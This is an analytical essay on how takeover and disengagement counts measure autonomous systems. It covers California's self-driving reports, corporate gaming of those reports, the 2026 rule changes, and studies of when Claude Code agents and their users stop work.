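Robbie Miller, a former operations manager in Uber's self-driving programme, thought many companies were abusing the definition. In The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019), he accuses them, without naming any, of "effectively erasing thousands of safety-related disengages" and adds that companies which report honestly look much further behind. By then he worked for a firm that sold driver assistance for trucks, so he had an interest in doubting fully self-driving rivals.

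Relabelling disengagements doesn't change the total, but it changes how readers interpret it. In the filings that Banerjee and colleagues studied, Bosch and GM Cruise classed all their disengagements as planned tests. That could mean that engineers created faults on purpose to see how the car responded. The law firm Fenwick (2020) points out that it could also mean the software was so immature that the company expected it to fail. Anyone who excluded planned tests before counting failures would find none at either company. Toyota's research arm labelled nearly all its disengagements "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", an even vaguer term that covered any kind of disengagement.

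Bosch reported 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles for the year to November 2017, but it had an innocent explanation for the high count. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) quotes the company as saying that it was developing technology for future projects and not trying to complete "an endurance run". Its three California cars concentrated on rare and difficult situations. This makes the total less alarming, but an outsider still can't tell which of the disengagements the engineers intended.

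### Easier miles

Switching to easier roads can improve a company's figure as much as better software can. Fenwick reports, without naming either side, that some companies have accused rivals of gradually making their test routes easier to give the appearance of progress. California's mileage records weren't detailed enough to check these accusations.

In the best-documented case of a company changing the roads it tests on, its figure got worse. Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, describes a large drop in Waymo's miles per disengagement. Waymo attributed the drop to a new vehicle, based on a Jaguar, but it had also shifted its testing from Silicon Valley to the much harder streets of San Francisco. Because the two changes happened together, nobody can separate their effects.

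In the year to November 2017, Cruise went from one disengagement per 395 miles in the first three months to one per 5,224 miles in the last three. It drove more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles that year in San Francisco, so moving to quieter towns can't explain the improvement, although Cruise could have chosen quieter streets or times of day.

However, Cruise's cars were in 21 of the 27 self-driving crashes reported in California that year, while driving only 26% of the miles. Cruise's disengagement figures were its best yet in September and October 2017, but it reported more crashes than disengagements in those months. This could happen without any misreporting, because a car that another driver hits from behind may stay in self-driving mode throughout.

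### Miles outside the reports

Companies could also test in states that did not require disengagement reports. Waymo cut its California mileage by about 45% in the year to November 2017 as it expanded in Arizona, which had no such requirement. It drove nearly two million miles nationwide in 2017, about 350,000 of them in California, so more than four fifths of its driving produced no public disengagement record. Claims Journal attributes the growth of testing in Arizona and Florida partly to the lack of disclosure rules. Waymo had another reason to be in Arizona, where it was building a passenger service.

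Leaving out other states can make a company look worse as well as better. Fenwick quotes the reporter Jack Stewart, who imagines a company testing a new, faulty version of its software near its California headquarters while an older version runs smoothly in Arizona. California's figures would reflect only the faulty version. A deployment permit also removed miles from the count, since companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service.

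For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. A car that disengaged every four miles on average would have about a 5% chance of completing that trip without disengaging. Meanwhile, Tesla was developing its "Full Self-Driving" product with data from customers' cars. The customers' takeovers never entered the record because Tesla told the state that the product was a driver-assistance system, a level of automation that was exempt from reporting.

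Templeton accepts that the label was partly true, because Tesla's drivers had to supervise the car the whole time. But so did the safety drivers in almost every other company's test cars. He estimates from videos and his own driving that Tesla's miles per intervention would have been among the lower figures in the state, though he could not tell which interventions were necessary.

The DMV had already rejected the same argument from Uber, which began a self-driving pilot in San Francisco in December 2016 without a testing permit. According to Templeton, the department told Uber that the permit requirement depended on the kind of system it was trying to build, not on whether someone was supervising. By early 2022 the state had not applied that standard to Tesla. A reporter at The Verge guessed that Uber had wanted to avoid disclosing its disengagement rate, but Uber did not confirm this.

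### Pressure on safety drivers

The most dangerous way to lower the disengagement count is to make safety drivers reluctant to take over. Most of the evidence concerns Uber, which grounded its test cars in March 2018 after one killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Uber used interventions to track its progress. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* describes an internal report from March 2017, when drivers in Arizona had to take control about once a mile. The Verge's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday’s fatal crash* summarises New York Times reporting that, a year later, drivers were still intervening more often than engineers had expected, which threatened Uber's schedule.

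After the crash, Uber admitted in its safety report that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives", as Business Insider reported in 2018. The concern was that if managers focus too much on miles driven without help, employees may feel pressure not to take over even when they should. This risk is plausible, but it isn't evidence that any driver actually held back.

Former drivers describe less direct pressure. CityLab (2018) interviewed two whom Uber had dismissed for safety infractions. Uber never gave them mileage targets, but one, Ryan Kelley, felt some managers pressed him to cover distance and skip breaks. Uber replied that drivers could rest whenever they needed to, without consequences. Neither man described a manager telling him not to intervene.

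The evidence on bonuses is also inconclusive. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, part of the federal investigation of the crash, lists professionalism, collaboration and initiative as the three criteria for the drivers' bonus, with no mention of miles or interventions. Business Insider's sources described separate bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people had received these and that it had since abolished them. Uber's internal audit did recommend changing how the company measured drivers' performance so that it rewarded safety.

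According to police, the safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up just as the car hit Herzberg, so the crash does not show a driver ignoring danger to protect a statistic. Uber's push for more miles may still have contributed. In late 2017 Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it log more miles with the same staff. Kelley thought the second person had helped to keep the driver alert and had watched the pavements for pedestrians. Uber insisted that this person had only taken notes.

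Business Insider also describes pressure to improve a different number, Uber's count of "bad experiences", such as hard braking that might startle a passenger. In November 2017 a product team set a goal of no more than one per ride for a year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They said that sudden manoeuvres could cause crashes and that the safety driver would deal with any real threat. The change would also have made the ride smoother. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the comfort target caused the decision.

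### The last seconds before a crash

If a system switches off just before an impact, the crash can look as if it happened under human control. In October 2021, a Pony.ai car hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its self-driving system shutting down. Templeton's account indicates that the car had no safety driver to take over. A rule that counted only crashes in which the system was still running at impact would have excluded this one.

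The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, deals with this by looking back over a fixed period. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash can be reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The order also covers failed or unfinished attempts to switch the system on during that period. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA asked to extend the reporting requirement and kept the same window.

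The Pony.ai crash would have to be reported under the current order. The system shut down 2.5 seconds before impact, well inside the order's window, and any property damage is enough to require a report when a car with a Level 3 to 5 system crashes without involving another vehicle. The company would have until the fifteenth of the following month to report it, or five days if a vehicle needed towing. Failing to report truthfully and on time can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

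Thirty seconds is much longer than the time drivers needed in the takeover experiments, which was typically about 11 seconds to respond and steer steadily. A window this long includes some crashes that a person causes well after taking over. That is acceptable for a regulator looking for possible defects, but treating every report as a failure of the automation would be misleading.

A late switch-off is also poor evidence that a company wanted to hide something, because a driver who switches the system off by braking at the last moment produces the same record. At Pony.ai, faulty diagnostic code caused the shutdown, and the company corrected it immediately.

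The automation level still affects what companies must report. For Level 2 cars, the order covers only crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. A crash could therefore write off a Level 2 car without being reportable, while the same crash in a Level 4 car would count. The 2025 version also dropped the requirement for companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. A month without a report may now mean either that a company had no reportable crashes or that it failed to report the ones it had.

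### Waymo and Cruise change their tune

Companies did not always object to the disengagement figures. In February 2019 Waymo published a chart of its improving disengagement rate and wrote, "A lower rate of disengagements shows that our cars are getting better". A year later it posted on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what Waymo's technology could do or how it compared with others.

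Cruise also changed its position on disengagements. In early 2018 it boasted that its latest monthly rate was equivalent to driving from San Francisco to Detroit and back between disengagements. In January 2020 its founder, Kyle Vogt, called it "a myth" that disengagements meaningfully signaled whether a car was ready for commercial use.

| Year to November | Waymo: miles per disengagement | Cruise: miles per disengagement |
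|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |

Waymo turned against the metric in a year when its own figure had risen by 20%. A cynic could point out that its lead over Cruise had almost disappeared, but Vogt also attacked the metric, even though Cruise's figure had more than doubled.

Waymo's two statements also conflict less than they first appear to. The 2019 post warned that disengagements were only one measure and called them "actually a good thing" when they came from trying new places or skills. The later tweet objected partly to comparisons between companies, which the DMV also discouraged. Still, the two statements can't both be right, because if a falling rate showed that the cars were getting better, it gave some insight into their capabilities.

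### What the companies feared

Safety drivers should take over at the first doubt, and companies feared that publishing the number of disengagements would make them hesitate. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project before co-founding the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging cars by their disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure to keep the number low when they have to act. Templeton agrees that companies should tell drivers to disengage whenever anything seems frightening, and that nobody should penalise them for it.

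Disengagement counts can also discourage useful tests. Urmson, in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, argues that too few disengagements may mean a car isn't meeting enough situations to learn from, while many similar ones suggest it isn't learning. A company that tests its cars at a city's hardest junctions may report more disengagements than its competitors even if its cars are improving faster.

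The count does not include simulation. Fenwick argues that this discourages companies from virtual testing, because low road mileage makes them look unprepared. Waymo was simulating 20 million miles a day by 2020, and Aurora was running more than 750,000 virtual tests a day. Aurora reported 13,429 road miles in self-driving mode for all of 2019.

Vogt wanted regulators to review large amounts of raw video instead, and Urmson wanted them to talk regularly with the companies. Either approach could give a regulator far more context than a spreadsheet, but the public still wouldn't have a figure it could check.

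The most serious of these objections is that drivers may hesitate to take over, but ending publication would not remove the pressure that makes them hesitate. Arizona did not require Uber to disclose its interventions, yet Uber's managers still used them to judge progress, and a driver can feel the same pressure from an internal target as from a public one.

Companies could protect cautious drivers by reporting only the takeovers that a simulation shows were necessary, as Waymo did. But this lets the company decide which events the public sees. Templeton suggests reporting takeovers in several categories, such as dangerous behaviour that would have ended in a collision, excessive caution by the car, and cases where the driver's concern proved mistaken. A cautious driver's unnecessary takeovers would then stay on the record, but in a harmless category. Templeton concedes that without audits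 it would be hard to ensure that every company sorted events the same way.

### The case for publishing

Consumer Watchdog argued that the public shared the road with these prototypes and had almost no other way to learn how they behaved. Its privacy and technology director, John Simpson, said that companies were using public roads as "their private laboratories" and that only California's rules let people see the results. At the time, federal regulators only asked companies for voluntary safety assessments, many of which Miller dismissed as glossy brochures.

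Simpson's point holds despite most of the companies' objections. A flawed figure can still prompt useful questions, such as why Cruise had most of the state's crashes while its disengagement rate was falling. Such figures are much weaker support for the rankings journalists based on them.

The companies were also responsible for some of the missing context. California already required them to describe conditions such as weather and traffic in enough detail to explain what had triggered each disengagement. Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that they were not doing this adequately. He considered some of their objections valid and others "disingenuous". Pete Kelly, an automotive analyst, put more of the responsibility on policymakers, who he thought should specify when a safety driver should take over.

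In August 2024 California's legislature passed AB 3061, a bill led by Assembly member Matt Haney to require more reporting. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records majorities of 31 to 7 in the Senate and 65 to 4 in the Assembly. An amended text on LegiScan addresses several of the old reports' weaknesses:

- Each disengagement report would give exact coordinates and identify who had started the disengagement, including a remote operator or a passenger.
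- Companies would report their miles by county, and separate the miles under human control from self-driving miles with and without a test driver.
- The quarterly summaries would cover companies that had deployed their cars as well as those still testing.
- The state would publish the reports from 2028, and a company that wanted to withhold a trade secret would have to justify it.

Outsiders could then have calculated a company's disengagement rate for each county, though still not for each type of road. The text did not separate cautious takeovers from necessary ones, so it would not have answered Urmson's main objection.

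Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 27 September 2024. The DMV had issued its own draft rules four weeks earlier, and the final version ended disengagement reporting in April 2026.

### A false crash report

Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving a federal agency a false record about its crash on 2 October 2023 to influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). The disengagement figures above, by contrast, don't prove that any company set out to deceive anyone.

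The driverless car dragged the pedestrian because it tried to pull over without detecting that she was underneath. The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the whole event, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing.

That afternoon Cruise filed a written report, which had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Although it gave NHTSA a copy of the video showing the dragging that same day, it did not correct its written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

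Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors pursue the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years. The California State Assembly recounts that the state's DMV had already withdrawn Cruise's driverless permit, after claims that the company, when presenting the crash, paused the video before the car dragged a woman. A disengagement count would not have exposed any of this, because the car had no safety driver to take over and was still driving itself when it dragged her.

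## What California now collects instead of disengagements

California ended disengagement reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The state had originally planned to expand them, and the draft that the California DMV released for comment in April 2025 would have made them monthly. The industry opposed this, and the department dropped the reports from a later version.

The department said it replaced disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued that test drivers often switch off the self-driving mode for routine reasons, especially during supervised testing, so a disengagement doesn't necessarily mean that something failed. The department accepted this argument and described the old rule as covering any deactivation, although the rule's own definition was narrower. The criticism applies much more to Apple's early reports, which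 included all disengagements, than to Waymo's. The department could also have addressed it by separating cautious takeovers from necessary ones.

California now collects six kinds of report. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the rules for test cars, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers cars in service, meaning those that companies sell, lease or use to carry paying passengers.

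| Report | Trigger | Who files it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | The person in the driver's seat takes over in response to a malfunction | Companies testing with a safety driver, monthly; companies with Level 3 cars in service, quarterly |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car gets stuck in a travel lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it | Companies testing driverless cars, monthly; companies with Level 4 or 5 cars in service, quarterly |
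| Hard braking | The self-driving system slows the car by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Companies testing cars, monthly |
| Miles | Any driving in self-driving mode on public roads | Companies testing cars, monthly; companies with cars in service, quarterly |
| Crashes | A crash in California that the federal order makes reportable | All of these companies, by the federal deadlines |
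| Police notices | An officer sees an alleged traffic violation and issues a notice | The company, within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 if the officer asks for priority review |

Four of the monthly testing reports (system failures, immobilisations, hard braking and miles) began 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if the count started on the day of adoption. The last full year of disengagement reports ended in November 2025, and the next reports would have been due in January 2027, so California's public record of test drivers' takeovers appears to have a gap of about nine months.

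### A wrong turn with nothing broken

The closest replacement for a disengagement is a takeover in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction that prevents the self-driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis". The malfunction can be in the system itself or elsewhere in the car, and the definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

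Companies must report every such failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next. This rules out Waymo's old practice of disregarding events that a replay showed to be harmless. But a company still has to decide whether a failure occurred.

Suppose a test car starts a left turn because its software confidently predicts that an oncoming van will slow down. The van keeps coming, and the car avoids a crash only because the safety driver is paying attention and brakes in time. This is a missed handover, even though all the sensors and computers are working normally.

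The old rule covered this takeover because safe operation required it. Whether the new rule covers it depends on what "malfunction" means. A company could argue that software running as designed has not malfunctioned, and that one bad prediction doesn't stop the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. But a system that turns in front of a van is hardly driving reliably. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) also lists other road users' actions and construction as possible causes, which suggests that the department meant the rule to cover more than broken parts. The broader reading, which would include this takeover, seems better.

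Drivers started 86% of the disengagements in California's reports for 2022 and 2023. If companies now report only the faults that a car detects in itself, most events of the kind they used to report will be missing from the new reports. A drop from the old disengagement totals to the new failure totals would therefore not be evidence that the cars had improved.

Companies had feared that drivers would hesitate to take over if every takeover made the published figure worse. Leaving out precautionary takeovers reduces that risk, although managers may still keep their own count.

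But precautionary takeovers also contain information. Safety drivers learn where a car struggles, so they may take over before a difficult junction every time. Because the car never gets a chance to fail there, the new reports could show nothing, just as they would if it handled the junction well. The old reports might have shown a cluster of disengagements on that type of road.

The failure report gives the date, the time and the location, with coordinates to four decimal places, or about 11 metres. This is an improvement because outsiders can look up the road. The form has no field for whether the car asked the driver to take over or the driver noticed the problem first. Reports can therefore look identical whether the car requested a needed handover or missed the need for one and the driver caught it. The form also doesn't record how the takeover ended.

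Companies choose from nine codes for the cause, and can enter more than one. The codes should make the reports easier to compare than the old free-text descriptions did, but "software issue" is a single code. Khan and colleagues sorted 82% of the 2022 and 2023 reports with a known cause into prediction, planning, perception, control and localization, and most of those would probably now be coded "software issue". The rule calls for the type of software issue and a plain-language description, but the form's instructions are to enter the code numbers, so some companies may provide nothing else.

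### Hard braking

Hard-braking reports cover moments when the car keeps driving itself, so they belong in the bottom row of the two-by-two table. A count of these events can't distinguish correct continuations, such as when a car brakes for a child who runs into the road, from missed handovers, in which the car gets into a situation it cannot handle and brakes late.

Companies must tell the California DMV what type of object the car's software identified as the reason for braking, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing. These details help more than the count. Without braking, a car closing at 10 m/s would hit an obstacle 20 metres away in two seconds and one 60 metres away in six. Companies can also report that the software identified no object, which might reveal cars that brake for no good reason.

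The thresholds were a compromise. In its reply to Waymo, the California DMV rejected a higher braking threshold of 8 m/s² because that would have excluded many safety-relevant conflicts. But after comments from companies, it limited the reports to roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, where it considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision. It also worried that the public would misread harmless braking as a sign of danger. That restriction excludes slower city streets, where a car is more likely to be braking for a pedestrian.

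A company can also lower its count by making its cars brake less, which would look like an improvement under California's new measure. A few months before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's engineers made this kind of change by turning off their car's ability to brake hard in an emergency.

The measure covers only braking by the self-driving system, not by the safety driver. The left turn in front of the van could therefore be missing from every report except the mileage total, unless a police officer saw it. A company has to submit the previous 12 months of hard-braking events when it first applies for a deployment permit, but once a car goes into service, the monthly braking reports stop and the rules require no other regular braking report.

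### Miles and crashes

The new mileage reports fill a large gap in the old ones, which left out cars in commercial service. Companies must now report the self-driving miles of each test car and each car in service, and must separate test miles with a safety driver from those without one. Makers of privately owned cars don't have to identify each vehicle.

The reports still don't break down miles by road type or speed limit, which is a particular problem for hard braking. Suppose two companies have identical software that brakes hard once per 1,000 miles on roads of 35 mph or more. One does 80% of its driving on those roads and the other does 20%. Dividing reportable events by total miles gives the first company 0.8 per 1,000 miles and the second 0.2, even though their software is the same.

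Companies send the state a copy of each crash report they file under the federal order, which counts a crash even if the system switched off up to 30 seconds before it. If the federal government withdraws the order, the California DMV will keep the June 2025 version of these requirements in force. A company with no crashes must also report that to the state. Federal regulators dropped this requirement in 2025, and restoring it in California makes it easier to tell a month without crashes from a missing report.

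Anyone with access to both crash reports and mileage could calculate a crash rate for every company, including those that have never published their mileage. Access may be incomplete, because companies can redact confidential business information. The redacted version "may be subject to disclosure" under the state's public records law.

Waymo wanted the state to judge companies by comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers. The California DMV called this a "compelling alternative" to indicators such as disengagements but rejected it because only large fleets have enough crashes for the comparison and the method would be too slow for oversight.

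A company can apply to put light vehicles into service after 50,000 test miles. If its cars crashed at the rate Banerjee and colleagues used as a benchmark for human drivers, one crash per 500,000 miles, it should expect 0.1 crashes over that distance. At ten times that rate, it should expect one crash but would still have a 37% chance of having none. The department therefore has good reason to collect more frequent events as well, but the rarity of crashes doesn't show that system failures and hard braking predict them any better than disengagements did.

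Waymo also objected to the cost of complying with the original draft, which it estimated at tens of millions of dollars over two years, mainly because of the new reports and the expanded disengagement reporting. The final rules dropped some of the requirements it had objected to, including written explanations of each hard-braking event.

None of these reports cover customers' takeovers in Level 2 cars. But the new definition of an autonomous vehicle includes any vehicle designed "with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above, and the department can use demonstrations and media reports as evidence of that goal. A company would now find it harder to avoid reporting by arguing that somebody is still supervising the car, as Uber tried to do in 2016.

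### What a police officer sees

Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law. The notice records the alleged violation, its time and location, and confirmation that the self-driving technology was engaged.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents the notices as a way to hold companies accountable for moving violations. The notices are also useful for measurement because someone outside the company decides that something went wrong. A car whose software drives through a red light with high confidence may record no failure, and a company can't report a mistake that neither its software nor its staff noticed.

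An officer has to be there and choose to issue a notice, so ten notices in one city and two in another might reflect different cars or different police departments. A notice also doesn't show that the car should have handed over control, since a car that runs a red light, for example, should have stopped rather than asked for help.

### When nobody is in the driver's seat

A driverless car can't hand the steering wheel to a passenger who has no role in driving it. Instead, people can become involved in several ways:

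- **A stop.** The car brings itself to a stable halt when it cannot or should not continue. This reduces the risk of a crash, but nobody has taken control yet.
- **Remote advice.** A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, such as a different way around an obstruction. The car still does the driving.
- **Remote driving.** A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from somewhere else in real time.
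- **Retrieval.** Somebody goes to the car and drives it away, or has it towed.

A remote assistant takes over one decision, while a remote driver takes over the driving. The California DMV had planned to require individual permits for both, but kept them only for remote drivers after companies pointed out that assistants don't control the car. It also thought permits for assistants would be a burden because assistants may change jobs frequently.

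A company must file an immobilisation report only when its car stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report gives the location, the speed limit and how many minutes the car was stopped before a person drove it. It also records what the company tried first, how the car finally left the lane, and whether it was on railway tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle.

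This is far better than relying on social media and news reports, but it still leaves out a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself, and one that ends its trip early but reaches the kerb. It is less clear whether a car that gets moving again on a remote assistant's advice counts. The definition seems to exclude it, yet the form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways a car may have left the lane.

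In the two-by-two table, an immobilisation shows that the system gave up, but not whether it needed to. A car stuck behind a fallen tree and one that mistakes a plastic bag for a rock could produce the same entry. Missed handovers don't appear. For example, Cruise would not have had to file an immobilisation report for the seconds in October 2023 when its car dragged the pedestrian.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco halted Waymo's driverless cars. Under the new rules, any of those cars that later continued without a human driver would not count as immobilised, however long it had blocked the street. The form includes a question about whether several of a company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of each other, which would help to identify a mass failure, but it covers only cars that already count as immobilised.

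The new reports should capture the worst blockages, when someone has to come and move the car. They may miss many of the shorter ones, though a bus stuck behind a stopped car is delayed just as much whether the car eventually drives off or is towed. A better measure for the city would be the total time that driverless cars block traffic lanes.

### How often the cars ask for help

None of the regular reports covers how often cars request advice from remote staff. A company whose driverless cars requested advice every mile could truthfully report no immobilisations, provided that each car got an answer and drove on.

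Companies must describe their remote operations when they apply for a driverless permit. The California DMV asks what triggers a request for assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay in the connection. These descriptions help the department judge whether the arrangement is safe, but they don't show how often the cars use remote assistance. The department dropped a separate requirement to state how many people would retrieve stopped cars, where they would be and how fast they would respond. Waymo had argued that these details change constantly and are commercially sensitive.

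For Level 4 and 5 vehicles in service, except heavy ones, companies must certify that emergency officials, such as firefighters, can reach remote staff within 30 seconds. This limit does not cover how quickly staff respond when a car needs advice.

A count of remote consultations per mile would have the same problems as a count of disengagements. A company might lower it by improving its software or by raising the threshold at which its cars ask for help. The count would still help show how much human work supports each driverless mile, especially if it were reported with how long staff took to answer and what the car did next.

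A car that fails to signal for help can be more dangerous than one that signals too often. For example, a driverless car might enter a closed freeway construction area and keep going past the police officers guarding it, without hitting anything.

This would be a missed handover, because the car should have stopped and sought help. Yet it might not appear in most of the new reports. The car wouldn't count as immobilised because it kept moving, there was nobody in the driver's seat to take over after a system failure, and without a collision there would be no crash report. The miles would count as ordinary self-driving miles. A police notice would be most likely to record the event, since officers would already be at the scene.

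## What records of deployed AI agents show

Companies that run AI agents can log every prompt, action and stop, far more than California ever required from companies testing self-driving cars. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code used such logs. It shows who stopped the agent, how often and why, but not whether the stops came at the right moments.

### How Anthropic counted stops

Anthropic divided each session into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks the user a question or is interrupted by the user. All three endings return control to the user, so the number of turns doesn't show how often the agent needed help. Anthropic therefore had its model Claude read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns in context, work out the reason for each stop, and group similar reasons.

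The study also compared users, periods and tasks:

| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
| Sessions in which the agent could act without any approval | about 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |
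| Tool calls with some human involvement, across customers' own agents | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (most complex tasks) |

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell by 39% while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, the two changes are better evidence that the agent improved than the fall in interventions alone, which could also come from shorter sessions or from staff trusting the agent more, as safety drivers can come to trust their cars. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure covers all sessions, and Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

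Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent can partly recognise its own uncertainty, but complex tasks also contain more decisions. If a hard task had five times as many points where the user's opinion mattered, an agent that asked twice as often would consult the user on a smaller share of them. Anthropic also warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may affect how often the agent asks.

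### Why the agent stops and why users stop it

The table gives the most common reasons. In it, a stop counts as ordinary workflow if the user and the agent were only exchanging choices, information or access, with no sign of an error or a risky action.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | Ordinary workflow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Yes |
| Agent | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Yes |
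| Agent | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Partly |
| Agent | To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Yes |
| Agent | To get approval before acting | 11% | No |
| User | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | No |
| User | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | No |
| User | Had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Yes |
| User | Wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | Yes |
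| User | Changed the requirements | 5% | Yes |

By this count, ordinary workflow accounts for at least 68% of the agent's stops but only 19% of all interruptions, listed and unlisted. A company could therefore cut the agent's stops by more than half by having it choose between approaches and run its own tests, without changing how it handles danger. The company could also remove the 11% of stops in which the agent asks for approval, and the total would barely change.

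The accuracy of the labels depends on how well Claude read the sessions. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the conversations, although they checked the classifications against internal data where possible. The figures come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Most importantly, the reason an agent stopped doesn't show whether it needed to stop. An agent that asks for approval before deleting a temporary file and one that asks before deleting a customer database would both fall into the 11%.

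### What other developers' logs show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on Anthropic's finding that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted. The paper uses almost 18,000 coding sessions, collected up to September 2026, from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted more often than the agent asked. The agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

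The two studies may count different things. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions that the agent asks through a dedicated tool, not those at the end of an ordinary message. A question asked through the tool also doesn't end the turn in their data, but it does in Anthropic's. The users differ too, since developers who publish their sessions are unlikely to be typical.

It can also be unclear whether the user or the agent started a stop. In about 15% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and move on to carrying it out, an action that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Claude Code normally shows the user its plan at that point and waits for approval, so in some of these turns the agent may have stopped first and the user then rejected its plan.

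Interruptions are also a small share of users' corrections. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted, for instance by reporting that a feature still didn't work. A count of interruptions misses this pushback because it came after the agent had finished its turn.

Even pushback is a poor guide to the errors that remain. Users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code or shared the work with them. But a security scanner found about three times as many new vulnerabilities when the agent wrote nearly all of the code (0.47 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared).

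The logs probably also leave out some of the worst sessions, because sessions in which a developer gave up and discarded everything never reached the public record.

### When more interruptions are a good sign

Experienced users interrupted Claude Code nearly twice as often as new users, although they were also more likely to let it act without approval. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something looks wrong.

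If this is right, the higher interruption rate may reflect better supervision. Most of Anthropic's paid testers let a clearly dangerous command through, so approving every action may be less strict than it sounds. Someone who lets 20 harmless edits through but stops the agent before it changes the wrong database has supervised it better than someone who approved all 21 actions.

Experienced users may interrupt more simply because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, or because their turns last longer, which leaves more time to interrupt. The study did not separate these causes, and it had no record of the errors each group missed.

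*SWE-Together* (2026) found a strong link in the opposite direction, with agents that needed more correction performing worse. It tested different agents with the same simulated user, who could comment after a turn but not interrupt during one. The two results are compatible because more corrections suggest a worse agent when the user stays the same, but may suggest a more attentive user when the agent stays the same. Both change at once in a company's logs, so a rise in interruptions could reflect either worse agents or more attentive users.

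### The same questions at different rates

For self-driving cars, the usual measure of exposure is miles. Agents have several possible units, and the choice can change the result completely. The agents in the SWE-chat data asked 8,601 questions through the dedicated tool, which gives these rates:

| Unit of exposure | Questions per 100 units |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | 0.4 |
| User prompts | 3.8 |
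| Sessions | about 48 |

An agent can seem almost independent when its questions are counted per action (0.4% of actions), but seem to need regular attention when they are counted per session (about one every two sessions).

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert. If new users' turns also contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained 12, the interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn would become 1.0 and 0.75 per 100 actions, so experienced users would interrupt less often per action. This is only an illustration, because someone can know a subject well and still be new to Claude Code.

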